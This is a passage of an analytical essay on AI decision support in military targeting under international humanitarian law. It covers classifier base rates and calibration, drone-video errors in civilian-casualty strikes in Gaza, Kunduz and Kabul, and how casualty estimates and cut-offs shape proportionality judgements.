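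| Timer | 4 minutes 23 seconds to target | Which precautions are feasible | Whether the target will really be gone if the strike waits |
| Drafted text | A summary of intelligence reports | All of these, if the commander reads it in place of the reports | What the summary leaves out |

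## Classification scores, drone video and distinction

Maven's yellow boxes mostly label objects, which an analyst can check against the picture. An analyst has more difficulty seeing whether someone is a fighter, because members of an armed group often wear no uniform and live among civilians. Software built to identify fighters scores people by how closely they resemble known ones, as Lavender reportedly did. Suppose the army in the tyre-workshop case runs such a classifier on everyone in the district, including the workshop's owner.

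### From phone records to a legal category

The developers train the software to distinguish people whom intelligence staff have listed as members of the armed group from people whom the developers assume to be uninvolved. If the list includes the group's clerks and cooks, the software will learn to find clerks and cooks as well.

The software works from features, meaning facts about each person that can be turned into numbers. For the workshop owner, these might include how often he phones listed members, how often he changes his SIM card and where his phone is at night. He repairs the group's vans, so he phones their drivers every week and his phone is next to theirs for hours, but the features don't include what they talked about.

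The classifier combines the features into a score of, say, 0.83. Someone on the staff has set the threshold at 0.80, so the owner's name appears with the label "probable fighter". A man who scored 0.99 gets the same label, and a man who scored 0.79 does not appear.

The legal question is whether a civilian has lost protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines direct participation as a person's specific involvement in acts of hostility, as distinct from the general conduct of the war. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, written by Nils Melzer, an act counts only if it is likely to harm the enemy's military or protected people and objects, if it causes that harm directly, and if its purpose is to support one side against the other. Mending a van usually fails the test of direct causation, while driving rockets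 to a crew about to fire them probably passes.

Under Melzer's guidance, an army may also attack a member of an armed group at any time if his continuous function is to fight, but not if he only keeps the accounts. The United States reads membership more broadly. On either reading, the staff need to know what the man does, but the classifier has measured only his resemblance to fighters. He may resemble them because he is one, or because they are his customers, cousins or neighbours.

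A score based on six months of phone records reflects habitual behaviour, which may be good evidence that someone belongs to an armed group but is weak evidence that a civilian is taking part in hostilities tonight. The workshop and its owner also need separate judgements. Rockets in the back room can make the workshop a military objective while the owner remains a civilian, whose expected death then counts in the proportionality judgement.

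Attacking people because they fit a pattern is older than machine learning. *Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages* describes how drone crews did so in what became known as signature strikes. In a bachelor's thesis from Leiden, *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making*, Qalyoen (2026) describes a bias in which people apply the characteristics of a group to an individual. A classifier of this kind is designed to make that same inference, which can be sensible when deciding whom to investigate but is a poor basis for an attack.

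The last person in the chain therefore has to supply what the earlier steps left out. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) says that the targeting rules bind only human decision-makers, so it is technically false to speak of a machine following the law. The wording on the screen can obscure this. "Probable fighter" sounds like a legal finding already made. Describing the same output as "phone use similar to that of listed members" would make it clear that the legal question is still open.

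### How often a flag is right

Suppose the district has 100,000 people, of whom 2 per cent are fighters and the rest are civilians. The classifier finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flags, or 27 per cent, are correct. Civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, so a small error rate among civilians produces more flags than a high success rate among fighters. Statisticians call the fighters' 2 per cent share of the population the base rate.

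If the classifier wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of civilians and finds 90 per cent of the fighters, it flags 490 civilians, and 79 per cent of its flags are correct. The error rate among civilians matters most here, and suppliers may leave it out of their brochures.

Suppose the screen shows "90%" next to the workshop owner's name. Most users would probably take this to mean a 90 per cent chance that he is a fighter. It might instead be the share of fighters that the system finds, in which case the chance that he is a fighter is 27 per cent. It could also be the share of flags that proved right in a sample, which is what officers reportedly meant by Lavender's 90 per cent, or a rank that puts him above nine-tenths of the district. An overall accuracy figure can be just as misleading. The classifier in the table classifies 94.9 per cent of people correctly, but a program that never flagged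 anyone would classify about 98 per cent correctly.

Trained professionals make this mistake too. In 1978, Ward Casscells, Arno Schoenberger and Thomas Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely someone who tested positive for a disease was to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. Eleven of the 60 gave the right answer, about 2 per cent. The most common answer was 95 per cent. Military analysts may do better or worse than doctors, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to avoid the mistake altogether.

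The difference between 27 and 90 per cent matters because of the rule on doubt. At 27 per cent, a flagged person is almost three times as likely to be a civilian as a fighter, and an attack based on the flag alone would be hard to defend on any reading of the rule. At 79 per cent, lawyers could disagree. That probability is fairly high, but an army that attacked everyone on the list would attack 490 civilians.

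No treaty or court has settled on a percentage for how sure an attacker must be. In *Above the law*, the legal scholar Shiri Krebs (2023) collects several attempts to define the standard. In a case about targeted killings, Justice Beinisch of Israel's Supreme Court required information that was "well based, strong, and convincing". The US *Law of War Manual* allows an attack even if some doubt remains, but treats being a man of military age as speculative grounds on its own. The manual's 2015 edition already ruled out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", as The Intercept reported in *American Drone Assassinations May Violate International Law, Experts Say* (2015). Checking only that a flagged person is a man would therefore add very little. It would remove the women the classifier had wrongly flagged but leave every wrongly flagged man on the list.

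A second source can add a great deal if it is independent. Suppose a second tool with the same error rates, but using different evidence, checks the original 6,700 flagged people. It flags 1,620 of the fighters and 245 of the civilians, so 87 per cent of the people flagged twice are fighters. But if both tools use the same phone records, they will tend to be wrong about the same people, and the second flag may add almost nothing. A screen that shows two green ticks should therefore show the source of each.

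### Who sets the threshold

At a lower threshold, the system flags more fighters but also more civilians. If the staff want more targets and lower the threshold until the system finds 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 8 per cent of the civilians, the list gains 100 fighters and 2,940 civilians. The new names carry the same label as the old ones, but only about 3 per cent of them belong to fighters.

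Whoever sets the threshold decides how many civilians will appear on the screen as probable fighters. That person may be an engineer or intelligence officer who made the choice months before any particular strike. A commander who treats everyone above the threshold as a lawful target lets that earlier choice settle any doubt about whether each person is a civilian. It would be safer to use the threshold only to select files for analysts to review, and then to judge separately whether each person is a lawful target. This works only if there are enough analysts, since a threshold that produces 9,740 names will leave them little time for each one.

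### What calibration can and cannot do

One answer to the confusion over "90%" is to calibrate the score so that it means what users think it means. With a calibrated score, the share of people at a given score who are fighters equals that score, so of 100 people scored at 0.80, 80 should be fighters. To check this, developers group past cases by score and compare each group's average score with the share who turned out to be fighters.

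Calibration is worth having, but a calibrated score can still hide differences that matter for targeting. A program that gave everyone in the district a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, because 2 per cent of them are fighters, but it could not tell fighters from civilians. A calibrated score can also average over very different groups. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people at 0.80 have been overheard giving orders to fire rockets and all are fighters, while the other 40 only phone fighters often and half of them are civilians. The score is correct for the 100 people overall, even though the proportion of fighters is 100 per cent in the first group and 50 per cent in the second. A commander would want to know which kind of evidence there is against the person she is considering as a target.

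A score can also lose its calibration when the army uses the classifier somewhere new. Suppose a camp holds 1,000 people, 20 per cent of them fighters. The original classifier, with its 5 per cent error rate among civilians, would flag 180 fighters and 40 civilians, so 82 per cent of its flags would be right. If the developers tuned the display to the camp and the army then used it in the district, the screen might still show 82 per cent when the true figure was 27, even with no fault in the software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists such drift and misplaced confidence among the common faults of decision-support AI, and warns that people tend to overtrust systems that seem authoritative.

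The hardest part is finding out who was a fighter. A hospital can often confirm a diagnosis later, but an army may never learn what a dead man did. If staff record him as a fighter because the system flagged him, the next check of the system will count its own output as proof. The scores could then match what intelligence staff already believed rather than who was actually a fighter.

Even a well-calibrated score usually gives the probability of only one fact, and a strike on a person depends on several. In a strike that relies on tracking a phone, the phone must be in the house the aircraft is about to hit (location), the man holding it must be the man in the file (identity), and the man in the file must be a lawful target (status). If each is 90 per cent likely and the errors are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but a screen that shows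 only the status score would show 90 per cent. If the errors are linked, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent.

Each kind of uncertainty also calls for a different check, and a single combined score does not show the user which one to make. Another drone pass may settle the location but will not show what a man did last month. Face recognition may help with identity, but it also has a base-rate problem. Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine, claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues describe the reliability of its system as unclear. Even at a hypothetical rate of one false match per 10 million comparisons, a search of 2 billion images would return about 200 false matches.

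### What people misread in drone video

Video lets an analyst look at the person instead of relying on a number, but forces using aerial images have still hit civilians. Krebs, a law professor at Deakin University in Australia, studied four such attacks by US or Israeli forces. She searched military reports and press coverage from 2002 to 2022 and chose each country's two most recent cases with detailed information available. A classifier's score was not decisive in any of her accounts, so the cases are evidence about how people interpret images.

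Krebs sorts the problems into three groups. Technical limits come from the sensor, which covers only part of the scene for part of the time, and may lack colour or sound or break down. Cognitive limits are errors of judgement that would occur with any kind of evidence, mainly confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept information that fits what one already believes. Human-technical limits arise when people work with the equipment. Vivid images draw users' attention away from other reports, and users trust the machine too much and lose the skill to manage without it. She also includes the way the view from above leads users to see individuals as interchangeable targets.

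In January 2009, Israeli soldiers in Gaza told members of the extended Al-Samouni family to gather in one house, where about 100 people spent the night. In the morning five men went outside for firewood. A projectile killed two of them, and further projectiles hit the house and killed 19 more people. The military investigation found that officers in the war room had mistaken long objects in a grainy drone image for rocket-propelled grenades, but it did not examine why they made the mistake.

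Technical limits made the image poor, and Krebs suggests that the officers readily thought of grenades because Palestinian fighters had used them in the preceding days. It is more troubling that the army's ground troops knew about the order to gather. This could have changed how the officers interpreted the image, but apparently they never considered it or gave it too little weight. In 2012 the military prosecution announced it would take no legal action.

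In July 2014, the Israeli army had intelligence that Hamas operatives would meet at a compound by Gaza harbour, where it had struck a container the day before. Drone operators saw figures run towards the container and identified them as operatives. The first missile killed one of them. The others fled along the public beach, where a second missile killed three more. The four dead were boys aged 10 or 11, and four other children were injured.

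Israel's military legal authorities closed the case in 2015 without criminal proceedings, and the Supreme Court rejected a final petition in 2022. The attorney general accepted that anyone on the ground could easily see that these were children, but held that the attack had to be judged from the position of the person who approved it, who relied on the aerial view. A military expert who reviewed the video agreed that it was very difficult to tell that the figures were not adults. This may excuse the operators, but it leaves open whether those who chose the method should have relied on video. If viewers could not tell a ten-year-old boy from a man, the video was weak evidence that no civilians were present, which is what the forces had used it to check.

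The operators filled in missing information with what they expected to see. One naval intelligence officer said he had a feeling that they had hit adults, because children run differently. The only visual sign on record was that the figures moved "swiftly", as children on a beach also do. The forces believed that a fence and a guarded gate kept outsiders away from the compound, but nobody used the drones to check. After the first missile, the operators had no doubts about who the figures were, but they radioed that they were unsure where the compound ended. Krebs found no sign that anyone answered before the second missile.

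In October 2015, the crew of a US gunship was looking for a Taliban-held building in the Afghan city of Kunduz. They had moved to a wider orbit after they thought they were under threat, which made the sensors less accurate, and the coordinates they had received led them to an empty field. About 300 metres away they found a large compound, which was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. When they returned the sensors to the original coordinates, they found the correct building and so had two candidates. They asked for a description and were told that the target had an outer wall, several buildings and an arch-shaped gate. The hospital had a gate with a covered overhang. The crew agreed that this matched the description, and their attack on the hospital killed 42 people.

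The US investigation listed twelve technical failures along with poor communication and coordination. The crew were using infrared sensors at two in the morning, which do not show the colours of a flag or a medical emblem. Krebs sees confirmation bias in how the crew looked for a matching gate and stopped when they found one. The navigator had questioned the distance between the two locations, and the television sensor operator had pointed out that nobody at the compound was behaving in a hostile way. Both doubts were sound, but the crew gave more weight to the matching gate.

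The Kabul strike of August 2021 is the most useful of the four cases for judging newer systems, because the surveillance was so extensive. Three days after a deadly attack on Kabul airport, US forces had intelligence that the Afghan branch of Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle in another attack. They saw a white Corolla drive to a compound they associated with the group, and up to four drones followed it for about eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. Analysts judged his route "erratic" and mistook the water containers he was loading for explosives. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

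The US investigation blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias, and found no violation of law. After a lawsuit by *The New York Times*, the military released 66 partly redacted pages in January 2023. They show that trees and an overhang blocked part of the courtyard, and that one analyst saw movement from the house too late to react. They also show that, after the strike was approved, a report arrived saying the attackers would wait until the next day. Acting on it would have meant dropping the assumption of an immediate threat, which was the justification for the strike. The staff did not want to lose sight of the car and went ahead.

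The arithmetic of the classifier applies here too. A white Corolla was not a distinctive car, so a match with the intelligence report was weak evidence. An observation should raise the probability of a plot only to the extent that it is more likely with a plot than without one. An aid worker makes several stops, picks up men and loads heavy containers with care on an ordinary day. Eight hours of such observations felt like a growing case but added little evidence, which shows how more video can make people more confident without making their judgements more accurate.

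### How much the four cases prove

Krebs chose attacks that went wrong, and she says they cannot show how often aerial video misleads people or prevents a mistake. The military itself identified confirmation bias in the Kabul case. In the other three cases, Krebs infers the biases from what the investigators wrote, and a simpler explanation, such as a poor image or a vague description, could account for much of what happened.

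Her claim that the view from above dehumanises people has the least support. She cites a US commander in Kunduz whose aerial picture convinced him that the area was "swarming with insurgents", but soldiers without drones use such language too. The argument that vivid images crowd out other information is stronger, because in both Gaza in 2009 and Kabul, a relevant non-visual report had too little effect.

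It also has some experimental support. Krebs describes a simulation by McGuirl, Sarter and Woods in which people made decisions under pressure using continuous aerial imagery and written and spoken messages. They trusted the imagery more than the other sources and cross-checked less, and nearly all missed important changes that the images did not show. The task was not a targeting decision, so the effect may be larger or smaller in targeting.

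*Through the Drone Looking Glass* (2025), Leiden University's announcement of a lecture Krebs gave that April, describes a series of experiments she has since conducted herself in Germany, Australia and the United States. Participants read hypothetical military scenarios that vary in the prominence of the drone images, the algorithm's level of certainty, whether a person or an algorithm reached the conclusion, and whether a person or an autonomous system carries out the task. This design could separate the effect of the images from that of the algorithm's certainty, which no investigation of a real strike can do. Krebs does not appear to have published the results.

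If the findings support Krebs, they may also affect the law. She argued in *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, a 2022 Lieber Institute post, that awareness of these biases may widen the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. An army that knows its analysts tend to see what they expect would find it harder to argue that another look at the same video was enough. The same caution applies to investigations after a strike. Wilke (2025) notes in *Looking Down and Looking Away* that armed conflicts are often represented through satellite images and drone footage. An investigator who replays the attacker's video will see what the attacker saw, as the expert on the Gaza beach case did.

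### The case for better sensors and classifiers

Krebs's own cases suggest that better aerial images would have saved lives, and she does not argue that armies would decide better without any. A sharper picture might have shown firewood at the Al-Samouni house, a view from a lower angle would have shown children on the beach, and a sensor that registered colour might have shown the hospital's flag. The 2023 revision of the US *Law of War Manual* lists visual identification by surveillance platforms among the feasible precautions for verifying a target. That is reasonable, since the alternative may be to attack a map reference without seeing what is there.

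Better classifiers would help too. In the district of 100,000 people, cutting the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 5 to 0.5 per cent would take 4,410 civilians off the list without removing any fighters. A classifier should also be compared with the analysts it assists, whose error rate is seldom known. If analysts working alone wrongly flag 10 per cent of civilians, even the classifier with the 5 per cent rate would be an improvement, provided they do not simply add its mistakes to their own.

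*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes how an AI assistant might work in an inhabited area. The assistant detects an armoured vehicle, alerts the operator, tracks the vehicle on a map and brings up the relevant rules of engagement. If the picture is unclear, it recommends sending a small drone for a closer look. This last step is the most valuable for distinction because the software recommends collecting more evidence when there is doubt. However, the scenario is a design and does not show that operators would wait for the drone.

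The strongest practical evidence for this side is still an anecdote, in which Maven quickly detected the shepherd whom an analyst had been slow to notice. A false alarm in that case would have delayed the crew only briefly.

That suggests setting different thresholds for different purposes. A label that exposes a person to attack needs a high threshold, because anyone wrongly flagged may be a civilian. A warning that a person may be a child, or that a building may be a clinic, should appear at a much lower threshold, since a real possibility is enough to raise doubt. If software had estimated a 30 per cent chance that the figures on the Gaza beach were children, a commander would have had good reason to hold fire, even though "adult" would still have been the most likely label.

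The Kabul strike is the main reason not to expect too much from better equipment. Investigators praised the quality of the surveillance there, yet the analysts still misread an ordinary working day. In a fair test of the software, analysts would review old video with known outcomes, half of them using the software, and researchers would count how many civilians each group missed or mistook for fighters. No military appears to have published such a test.

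## Casualty estimates and proportionality

Suppose the staff in the tyre-workshop case conclude that the group keeps rockets in the building, which makes it a lawful target. They still have to forecast how many civilians a strike would kill or injure, so that the commander can judge whether the harm would be excessive. US staffs use a set method for this, and the forecast usually reaches the commander as a single number or risk level. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that such numbers can displace the judgement the law requires. Others reply that without the numbers, commanders would judge less consistently and nobody could check their decisions afterwards.

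### From a bomb to a number of deaths

An instruction that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2009 is one of the fullest public accounts of the method for estimating collateral damage. They have revised it since and keep the data on individual weapons secret. Staff work through up to five levels, each of which needs more information than the one before. They can stop early if they find no civilians or civilian buildings within reach of the weapon.

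For the workshop, with invented figures, the work might go like this:

1. The staff establish the outline and use of the target, and look for protected places nearby.
2. They pick a bomb and look up the distance at which its blast and fragments could still kill people, which is 40 metres.
3. They draw a circle with that radius around the aim point. Two houses stand partly inside it, with about 200 square metres of floor space exposed.
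4. They look up how many people such houses usually hold. The table assumes three people per 100 square metres at night, which makes six.
5. They multiply the six people by the share whom the bomb would probably kill at that distance, here 40 per cent, and get 2.4 deaths.

The weapons specialist could have arrived at "two or three people" this way. A smaller bomb that reached only half the floor space would lower the estimate to 1.2, so the method helps staff take precautions as well as forecast deaths. Under the 2009 instruction, staff consider another weapon or delivery method before they estimate casualties.

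The least reliable input to a casualty estimate is usually the number of people present. Nobody has counted the people in the two houses, so the estimate uses the table's average for houses of that kind at that time of day. If relatives from a bombed village have moved in, the real number could be twice as high.

US forces have long used software for much of this work. One program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, helps staff locate a target, measure its coordinates, choose a weapon, estimate the damage and produce the graphics for the file. Machine learning could improve the population figure by using recent images or phone data instead of a fixed table, but it could also apply a crude assumption to thousands of buildings. The Israeli officers who described Lavender to Yuval Abraham said the army's software started from the number of people who lived in a house before the war, then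 reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If the army believed that half of them had gone, the software counted five people in a house with ten residents, even if all ten were still at home. According to the officers, the army did not usually watch the house to check.

A commander who reads "5" in a target file cannot tell whether an analyst saw five people go indoors or a program halved a figure from an old register. The analyst's count is much more trustworthy, and one more drone pass would improve it far less than it would improve the program's estimate.

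### What the figure leaves out

Even a careful estimate covers only part of the harm a strike may cause. Depending on the method and the country, it may leave out:

- secondary explosions, such as the rockets in the workshop going off, which the 2009 instruction excludes because staff cannot predict them consistently
- people who happen to drive or walk past
- bombs that miss or malfunction
- deaths from the loss of services, for example if the blast cuts the power to the town's water pumps
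- displacement, when families lose their homes or flee the area
- lost livelihoods, mental harm, and damage to cultural sites or the environment

The first omission is a problem in this case because the rockets the strike is meant to destroy might explode and flatten the rest of the street.

The proportionality rule covers injuries and damage to civilian objects as well as deaths, so a count of deaths alone is narrower than the legal test. Lawyers still debate how much wider the test is. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* on a report by the London institute Chatham House says the report tries to clarify several points, including foreseeable "knock-on" harm and which types of injury count. If a commander can foresee such harm, for example to civilians when pumps stop working, there is a good case that she has to take it into account, even if the software has no field for it.

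A casualty count also gives everyone the same weight. *Collateral kids* (Provost and Wijenayake, 2024) examines how commanders should weigh the lives of children under the proportionality rule. A commander cannot consider that question if the screen shows only a total and not how many of the expected casualties are children.

The estimate also depends on distinction, because staff do not count people they take to be fighters. Suppose the classifier described earlier, whose flags were correct 27 per cent of the time, flags four men who sleep in one house. Staff treat all four as fighters and enter zero expected civilian deaths. On average, about three of the four would be civilians (4 × 0.73). If a strike killed all four, the estimate would be about three deaths too low, even with the correct bomb radius and population table.

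Failure to identify the target seems to be a common error. Gregory McNeal, a US law professor, reported in 2014 that it explained about 70 per cent of the collateral damage cases in the US military data he had obtained. Better blast models would have made no difference in those cases.

### One forecast on six screens

Suppose a hall stands next to the workshop. The analysts think there is a 70 per cent chance that it will be empty on the night of the strike, a 20 per cent chance that a family of five will be sleeping there, and a 10 per cent chance that it will be sheltering thirty displaced people. The bomb would kill everyone inside and nobody else. The average, or mean, number of deaths is then

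0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.

The army requires higher approval for any strike expected to kill more than 10 civilians, so whether a strike needs that approval depends on the casualty estimate the software displays.

| What the screen shows | Figure | Can the commander approve the strike herself? |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely number of deaths | 0 | Yes |
| Mean number of deaths | 4 | Yes |
| Number that deaths have a 90% chance of not exceeding | 5 | Yes |
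| Number that deaths have a 95% chance of not exceeding | 30 | No |
| Worst case | 30 | No |
| Chance of more than 10 deaths | 10% | The rule does not say |

All six figures are correct and come from the same forecast. A commander who sees a zero will probably think the strike endangers nobody, while one who sees a thirty will probably ask for a smaller bomb or another night. The mean of 4 is a sensible compromise for some purposes, but it is not a possible outcome, since the strike will kill nobody, five people or thirty.

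The most likely number of deaths can also stay the same while the danger grows. Suppose a new report raises the chance that thirty people are in the hall from 10 to 30 per cent and lowers the chance that it is empty to 50 per cent. The most likely number of deaths is still 0, and the mean rises to exactly 10, the most the commander can approve on her own authority. Whether the display shows the most likely number or the mean, she could approve the strike herself, despite a 30 per cent chance that it would kill thirty people.

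Strikes with low individual estimates can also kill a great many civilians in total. A commander who approved 100 strikes with the original forecast should expect about 400 civilians to die, 300 of them in the ten or so strikes that hit a full hall. If her screen showed the most likely value for each strike, the estimates would total zero. A cut-off applied to one strike at a time does not limit the total deaths, whichever figure the staff compare with it.

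The treaty does not specify which casualty estimate to use. It refers to an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and the lawyers who wrote that phrase did not have a statistical mean in mind. But if staff had recorded a one-in-ten chance of thirty deaths, it would be hard to argue that those deaths were unforeseeable.

The full forecast also shows what is worth checking. Most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that displaced people are in the hall. If a check rules that out, the mean falls from 4 deaths to about 1.1 (a 22 per cent chance of five deaths). If it finds thirty people there, the commander has learned the most important fact about the strike. A commander who saw only the mean of 4 could not tell from it that checking the hall could change the decision, and the duty to take feasible precautions is largely a duty to make such checks.

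Experts can judge the same risk differently depending on how it is worded. In 2000 Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Some read that patients like him had a 20 per cent chance of committing a violent act, and 21 per cent of them refused the discharge. Others read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit one, and 41 per cent refused, probably because this wording made them picture actual violent people. Commanders may differ from clinicians, but they would probably also respond differently to "in 10 of 100 such strikes, thirty people die" than to "a 10 per cent risk of thirty deaths".

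### Thirty, ten, zero, twenty

Casualty cut-offs are older than some histories suggest. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, Michael Gordon of *The New York Times* reported that the commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them.

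The threshold of 30 was in use in 2003, so the United States cannot have introduced the practice in 2011, as some accounts say. The name also seems to be older than 2011, because the 2009 instruction refers to a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The 2011 date may belong to a particular version of the policy.

The values have varied widely since then. At times US commanders had a cut-off of zero, so they had to refer any strike expected to kill civilians to a more senior officer. In the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the value depended on the type of target and the population density around it. Tom Vanden Brook of *USA Today* reported in April 2016 that commanders there had been given more freedom and could now approve strikes expected to kill up to 10 civilians in some areas. Dorsey notes that other Western states in the coalition also used such values.

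By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the value from its doctrine, reportedly because it had not worked well. That year's doctrine still kept the mechanism of referring some strikes to a higher level.

Israel's armed forces reportedly used much higher values in Gaza. One officer told Abraham that the army could, without special permission, bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if the strike would kill 20 civilians. In December 2024 Patrick Kingsley and colleagues at *The New York Times* reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack that day, but said its forces had followed the law.

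These figures are not directly comparable. A value of 30 may be the point at which a strike on a head of state must be referred to the Secretary of Defense, while a value of 20 may be the limit within which a mid-ranking officer can approve a strike on a junior fighter. Judging any of these figures requires knowing what kind of target it applies to, who may approve a strike below it and what happens above it.

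Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, argues that critics misunderstand the purpose of the US cut-off values. He says they were meant to make a commander stop and refer a difficult decision to someone more senior, not to define how much civilian harm the law accepts. He is right that a cut-off is separate from the legal limit, and a cut-off used as he describes adds a more senior person's judgement to the commander's.

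It is less clear that the second judgement changes much. If Gordon's figures are right, Rumsfeld did not refuse any of the strikes referred to him. Commanders may have dropped weak proposals to avoid defending them in Washington, in which case the rule worked before those proposals reached him. Or the referral may have been a formality. The approval rate alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

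A cut-off also gives planners a reason to lower their estimates. If the limit is 30 and the estimate is 34, they will look for ways to bring it down to 29. If they choose a smaller bomb or a later hour, the rule has probably saved lives, but if they assume that more of the neighbours have fled, they have changed only the number. The commander would see 29 either way, so a useful file would show the earlier estimate and what the staff did to lower it.

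Whether a strike is referred to a senior officer also depends on the display. In the case of the hall, a screen showing only the most likely number of casualties would never trigger a referral, so the engineer who chose that display has in effect decided which strikes the senior officer hears about.

### The argument that numbers displace judgement

Critics of quantification worry less about whether a figure is wrong than about how it affects the reader. Dorsey's version of the argument has several steps, some better supported than others.

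No formula can settle a proportionality judgement. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by Dorsey and the law professor Luke Moffett, calls the judgement "not quantifiable, but contextual". Few lawyers would dispute that, and the same position appears in US doctrine.

*Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, by the legal scholars Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll, argues that proportionality and AI decision support are similar because both build on cost-benefit analysis and encourage people to turn the world into data. On this view, the way of thinking built into the software was already part of the law. Commanders already had to weigh losses against gains, so a machine that claims to help with this was always likely to appeal to them.

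The software gives expected deaths as a number, while military advantage is usually described in words or given as a rank in a priority list. Dorsey thinks that people who work with such numbers start to neglect whatever has none, an error known as the McNamara fallacy after the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War. Officials in that war used the Hamlet Evaluation System to grade villages on factors such as enemy presence and government control. The grades looked exact but rested on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports, and they missed much of what was happening in the villages.

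The omissions from casualty estimates fit this pattern well, but they support two different remedies. A staff could rely less on the estimate, or it could start to estimate the omitted harms, such as how many people would lose their water supply. Dorsey prefers human judgement to more modelling. Modelling seems worth trying at least for water supplies, because a commander is unlikely to know intuitively how many households depend on one pump.

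Dorsey warns that the casualty estimate from phase 3 may constrain the commander's own judgement in phase 4 through anchoring. A casualty cut-off can have the same effect. Officers who are used to a limit of 20 may see 12 expected deaths as moderate, even though nobody has asked what the strike would achieve.

A casualty cut-off may also weaken precautions. If the estimate is 4 civilian casualties and the cut-off is 10, staff may stop looking for ways to reduce the estimate to 1. Dorsey and Moffett, writing for the Lieber Institute, go further and say that states are already putting proportionality first, accepting some civilian harm instead of doing the slower work of avoiding it. They give no figures for how often this happens, and the 2009 US instruction puts precautions first. Staff under pressure might still follow the instruction on paper while aiming only to keep the estimate below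 the cut-off.

Dorsey argues that AI mainly makes existing habits faster and more widespread. Software can use past strikes and general patterns to estimate casualties for every building in a city. Dorsey expects officers to treat these estimates as optimised answers and approve them without much thought. Over the years, they would lose the ability to judge proportionality themselves. Each accepted level of harm could also become the starting point for the next, so the number of casualties tolerated would gradually rise.

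The evidence for this last step comes mostly from other fields. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before their clinics introduced an AI tool and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. It also measured a perceptual skill, and nobody knows whether people lose the ability to make value judgements in the same way, such as judging that thirty deaths would be excessive. A gradual rise in casualty cut-off values is plausible, but US values have not risen steadily. They fell from 30 to zero in some operations and later rose to 10.

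### Choice architecture and the reasonable commander

Taylor Woodcock, a legal researcher in Amsterdam, reaches similar conclusions by a different argument in her doctoral thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026). She accepts that people who use decision-support systems may keep the capacity to decide, but argues that the systems affect the "choice architecture", the way options and information are arranged for them. With each of the six displays, for example, the commander is free to refuse the strike but has little reason to if the screen shows a zero.

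Woodcock distinguishes software that supplies information from software that would recommend whether an attack is proportionate, and she considers the second kind unfit for that task. Such a model would compare the proposed strike with earlier ones in its training data and predict how people would have classified it, without weighing the expected civilian harm against the anticipated military advantage. It might also rely on irrelevant features. In an interview for the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), she recalls a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs very well but actually relied on snow in the background. Similarly, if past commanders usually approved night strikes, a proportionality model could learn to rate strikes as proportionate because they take place at night.

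Developers are interested in automating at least part of the proportionality judgement. For *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War*, a 2026 Amsterdam thesis, Klaudia Klonowska interviewed military practitioners about attempts to encode the legal notion of reasonableness in software. These attempts fall short of a working system that recommends attacks as proportionate, and no armed force has publicly said that it uses one.

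Woodcock argues that a decision-support tool could change what the law requires of a "reasonable commander" without anyone breaking the law, because the meaning of "reasonable" comes partly from what commanders normally do. If every staff adopts a tool that displays the mean, relying on a mean of 4 becomes normal. A commander who kills thirty people after seeing that figure can then say that any of her colleagues would have approved the strike, and the law may treat the system's error as a reasonable mistake because she could not have foreseen it in this case.

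If an interface shows a commander a single casualty estimate, such as "4", but the full forecast is two clicks away, a court could find that she should have opened it. This provides some legal protection, but not if the system stores only the "4", because then neither she nor the court can see the full forecast.

Woodcock wants commanders to be able to hesitate, and worries that the use and speed of AI can "close the space for hesitation". Numerical casualty estimates need not have this effect, since most people would hesitate longer over "thirty people, one chance in ten" than over "collateral risk assessed as low". Her objection applies more strongly to displays that reduce an uncertain forecast to a single reassuring value, and to schedules that leave no time to think about any value.

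### How well people judge without the numbers

Defenders of numerical casualty estimates usually argue that they make proportionality judgements more consistent and easier to review. The argument about consistency holds only if unaided judgement is inconsistent, and there is some evidence that it is.

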